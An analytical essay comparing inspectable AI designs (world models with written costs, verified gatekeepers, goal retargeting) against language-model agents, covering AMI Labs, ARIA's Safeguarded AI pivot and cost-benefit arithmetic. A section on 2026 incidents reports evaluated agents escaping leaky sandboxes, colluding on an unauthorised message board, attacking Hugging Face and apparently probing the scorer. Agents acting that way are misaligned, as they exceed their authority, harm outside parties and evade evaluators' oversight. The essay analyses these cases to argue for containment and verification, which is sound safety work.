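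There is also a little evidence about how much computation these designs need. In December 2025, LeCun and several future AMI staff published VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that answers questions about images. LeMagIT reports that it matches the best models with 2 billion parameters while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. However, the test covered visual understanding, not planning.

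LeCun's timetable is unclear. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, he told Wired in March that AMI would release its first models "quickly". In July he told the BBC that the company would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. He has also indicated that AMI may have no product for about five years. These statements may be compatible if he means research models in one case and commercial products in another. At a panel in September, Rabbat said the company was still in its research phase, and he later told Cadena 3, in *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, that it had no plans to announce products or dates.

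FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the median date for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface at May 2028, with an 80 percent interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gave AMI a 15 percent chance of beating the best language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which is a reason to discount the figures a little. However, to beat them on a benchmark, AMI would have to release a system and enter it in a direct comparison, which a company that sells to factories has little reason to do. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* says AMI isn't trying to compete with chatbot makers.

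World models could also succeed without the part of LeCun's design that people can inspect. Odyssey, a Californian company, opened a public preview of its world model Odyssey-3 in the autumn of 2026. According to Inc. Russia, developers connect the model to a specialised controller for each use, and the controller turns the model's predictions into commands. Odyssey says that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to train controllers for several robot arms, and that the arms recovered from failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. It also says that a controller trained on about two hours of one video game could play a different one. These controllers are trained without a written objective, so if this approach wins the market, robots will have better predictions but people still won't be able to read their objectives.

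World Labs, another competitor, already sells the public a product called Marble, which creates virtual environments that people can explore. AMD plans to buy the company for $8.2 billion. *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, a November issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that World Labs has released Atlas to developers. AMI has released nothing comparable, so it is behind in the markets for both world models and agents.

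### LeCun's case against language models

In January 2026, according to NYU Courant (2026), LeCun warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end" by concentrating on language models. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code and will be useful wherever code is. But he doesn't think this will lead to human-level intelligence. The reason given in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) is that language models handle sequences of symbols well but don't understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

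LeCun supports this by comparing amounts of data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* gives his estimate that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. That is about 1.7 megabytes per waking second. The comparison is a good argument for training on video, but a byte of video usually carries less information than a byte of text because each frame is nearly the same as the last. It also doesn't favour one architecture, since developers can train language models on video too.

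His next argument is about architecture. AMI Labs says that data from cameras and other sensors is continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable, so models that try to generate it in full do poorly. The robot trials of V-JEPA 2-AC support this, because a planner based on generated video was far slower and never completed the harder task. Odyssey-3 is evidence against it, because it generates video and, if the company's account is right, is good enough to control a robot arm. I consider the question open. Fortune (2026) makes the narrower point that robots can't learn much from models trained on books, which few people would dispute.

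LeCun's most relevant argument is that an agent can be reliable only if it predicts the results of its actions before taking them (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). Software agents complete long tasks without a separate world model, which seems to contradict him, but they can run a program, read the error message and try again, and this can replace a good deal of prediction. A robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage. The argument is therefore strongest for irreversible actions, where it may well be right. Even then, it supports having a world model and not necessarily a written cost.

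### How the UK programme changed course

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme shows how an inspectable design fares as language models improve. In 2024 the programme set out to prove that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that this was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme had set aside £18 million of its £59 million budget for machine learning, mainly to fine-tune models for modelling and proof.

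In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part just before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the director, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same thing. He had come to expect general models to gain many of the necessary abilities "by default", so he thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked why they didn't stop immediately.

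ARIA next changed which applications it would fund. It had planned to fund guaranteed AI for physical systems, to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA's programme page, that plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous dual-use AI openly available, but events had ruled that out. ARIA dropped the second phase of this work and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple then became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it started, became director.

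Under Ammann's May 2026 thesis, the £18 million moved to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient. A new funding call asked teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has little time to show results outside software.

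### Why progress made proofs cheaper and the plan harder

seL4's developers wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, the toolkit from MirrorCode would need about 370,000 lines of proof, which nobody would pay people to write for a bioinformatics program. AI agents might write them cheaply, and a proof checker would reject faulty proofs. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is good for training AI because a program must be right in every case to pass, not only in the cases that a set of tests covers.

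The software is an obstacle as well as the labour, because existing proof software is designed for a human user. Ammann wants to rebuild it so that many agents can work in parallel on their own copies, and so that adding a fact doesn't require checking everything again. She also notes that agents currently write code faster than anyone can verify it, so making proofs easier to produce may only keep the backlog from growing.

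People still have to specify what should be proved, and the effort this takes has fallen much more slowly. One team in the programme, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals to build its models and find useful applications. AI could help organise such interviews, but the knowledge has to come from people, who may disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this as a separate research problem that includes how to combine the preferences of everyone a specification affects.

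Besides proofs that were easy to produce, the original plan needed developers to accept a gatekeeper in place of direct access to a powerful model. Faster progress made this less attractive, because as general agents improve, users give up more by staying within the fields that people have modelled. If a dangerous model is openly available, anyone who wants to misuse it can bypass the gatekeeper. Governments would also have had to reach agreement within a few years, during which METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI agents can complete grew from minutes to at least 16 hours.

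ARIA's decision seems right to me on these facts, but it weakens the case for gatekeepers as a general answer to powerful AI. The revised programme protects particular systems against AI that other people deploy. It also depends more on that AI than the old plan did. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much they can help.

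### The price of retargeting

If retargeting worked, it would need the least computation of the three designs to run. Developers would train a network as usual. Editing its weights would add no computation when it runs, and editing its activations would add very little. In a language model with 8 billion weights, adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 additions for each word fragment, compared with around 16 billion operations for the rest of the calculation. A company could also apply the method to its best model, whereas a planner or a gatekeeper would require replacing that model.

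These savings are hypothetical until someone can find a general search and a goal slot in a capable network. Experiments so far have found plans, habits and planned rhymes, but neither of these components. It is therefore unknown how much research finding them would take, and the work might have to be repeated for each new model, which may represent its goals differently from the last one. Wentworth's procedure also repeats the search for the goal during training, so the tools for finding it would have to be fast as well as accurate.

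I think this makes retargeting a reasonable research bet but a poor basis for a product plan, because a developer can't schedule the discovery it depends on. If the discovery came, little would prevent adoption, since retargeting would be inexpensive to run. Tools that could read a goal but not change it would also be useful, and a developer could use them on a language-model agent without making it less capable.

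### Prompts and published rules as objectives

A possible objection is that language-model agents already have readable objectives. Users describe the task in ordinary words, and developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If these instructions and rules are enough, there is no reason to accept the alignment tax.

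A prompt is easy to find, but it fails the location check because it is only one input to the network that chooses the plan. If the user of a language-model agent writes "do not touch anyone", no line of code applies that sentence to each plan the way the warehouse planner's code applies the weight w. The network may give the sentence a lot of weight, or only a little when the order is urgent, and a reviewer can't look up which.

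Developers use published rules to train a language model and to judge its answers, so the rules state what the developers wanted the model to learn. Reading them can't show whether the model learned it, which is the question of inner alignment. How a model interprets the rules also determines what they mean in practice, so two models given the same rule against exceeding their authority may treat different actions as violations.

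Prompts can express aims that nobody knows how to write as a cost function, such as making a letter sound less angry. Published rules also give outsiders a standard for calling a particular action a fault and asking the developer to fix it. A readable instruction and plenty of testing are probably good enough for most everyday uses, but they don't verify the agent's goals, because the only evidence that it follows the instruction is its past behaviour.

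### Agents that exceeded their authority

Several incidents in 2026 tested how far instructions control an agent. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun blames the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he calls leaky and badly designed, and he thinks such incidents are entirely preventable.

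METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

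LeCun is right about containment, since better isolation would have prevented both the message board and the attack, whatever the agents were aiming at. His claim that they did exactly what they were asked is much harder to accept. The agents were asked to hack, but not to attack another company or research the scorer. METR had to infer the motive from the agents' actions and messages to each other, because nobody could read it from the task they had been given.

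Even on LeCun's interpretation, the incident is a good argument for guardrails. An agent that causes harm by doing exactly what it is asked has an objective that lacks a limit, like the warehouse robot whose objective includes only travel time. In his design, someone could find the omission by reading the code. A language-model agent would need the limit in its prompt and a separate barrier in case the prompt didn't work.

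### Hybrid designs

A designer can use a language model for one part of a system and a planner for another. For example, a robot can use a language model to understand spoken orders and a planner to choose its movements. FutureSearch reports that Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, regards world models as complementary to language models.

In the simplest hybrid, the language model reads the request and proposes several plans. A world model predicts the result of each, and the planner uses written costs and limits to choose which one the robot carries out. Suppose the language model in the warehouse proposes only plans A and C. The planner rejects A because its probability of contact exceeds the limit of 0.01. It chooses C, so the trip takes 30 seconds instead of the 16 that plan B would have taken, but nobody is hurt. If the language model proposes only plan A, the robot stops and waits.

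This arrangement keeps most of the language model's flexibility, but the written cost can only rank the plans that the language model proposes. A reviewer who wants to know why a plan was never proposed would have to look inside the language model. A language model that proposes thousands of plans could also exploit the world model's errors, as the planners' own searches did in Tian and colleagues' tests.

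For goal verification, it is better to have the language model write the objective and a separate search do the planning. The user describes the task, the language model turns the description into a cost function or a specification, and a person reviews it before the system acts. Ammann's programme is funding tools that help people translate between informal intentions and formal statements. If the draft sets w to 100, the reviewer can run the planner with that value and see that it chooses plan A. The reviewer can correct the language model's misunderstandings in the written objective, but only by reading it carefully, which will become harder as these documents get longer.

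False alarms may slow a checked agent down more than the computation needed for checking. If a gatekeeper wrongly blocks 2 percent of acceptable actions, an agent that takes 100 actions per task will have at least one false alarm in 87 percent of its tasks, assuming the errors are independent. If it wrongly blocks 0.1 percent, about 10 percent of tasks will have one. Each alarm needs a fallback or a person to resolve it, and people who deal with many false alarms tend to start approving everything. Comparisons with an unchecked agent should therefore measure both the harm the gatekeeper prevents and its rate of false alarms on ordinary work.

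### Where assurance is worth its price

Let p₀ be the chance of a serious failure per task without the inspectable design and p₁ the chance with it. If a failure costs L and the design adds Δ to the cost of each task, it pays for itself when

(p₀ − p₁) · L > Δ.

Suppose an agent that drafts emails makes a damaging mistake once in 1,000 emails, and each mistake costs £50. A perfect guarantee against such mistakes would be worth only 5 pence per email. If an agent that sets the output of power stations causes a £10 million blackout once in 10,000 decisions, a perfect guarantee against blackouts would be worth £1,000 per decision. The power company could pay a team of engineers to write the model. Nobody could write an adequate specification for the email agent at any price.

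The organisations building these designs have chosen similar fields. Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. LeCun has talked about industrial processes, power plants and drug manufacturing. In a power plant, instruments measure the quantities that matter, and engineers already have equations for much of the process. Mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. A language model's broad knowledge is less of an advantage there than in an office.

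Cybersecurity is the nearest opportunity for these designs, because verifying software doesn't require a model of human behaviour or the weather. In DARPA's HACMS programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. Language-model agents let more people carry out sophisticated attacks, which raises p₀ for every system without such verification and makes verification more valuable.

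Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for traffic that once ran over private wires. A similar barrier would suit the evaluations in which agents have escaped. It would need only a short specification, such as "these agents may connect only to these machines", and a proof that the barrier enforces this rule would hold whatever the agents were trying to do. The designers would still have to ensure that none of the permitted machines could relay messages to the rest of the internet.
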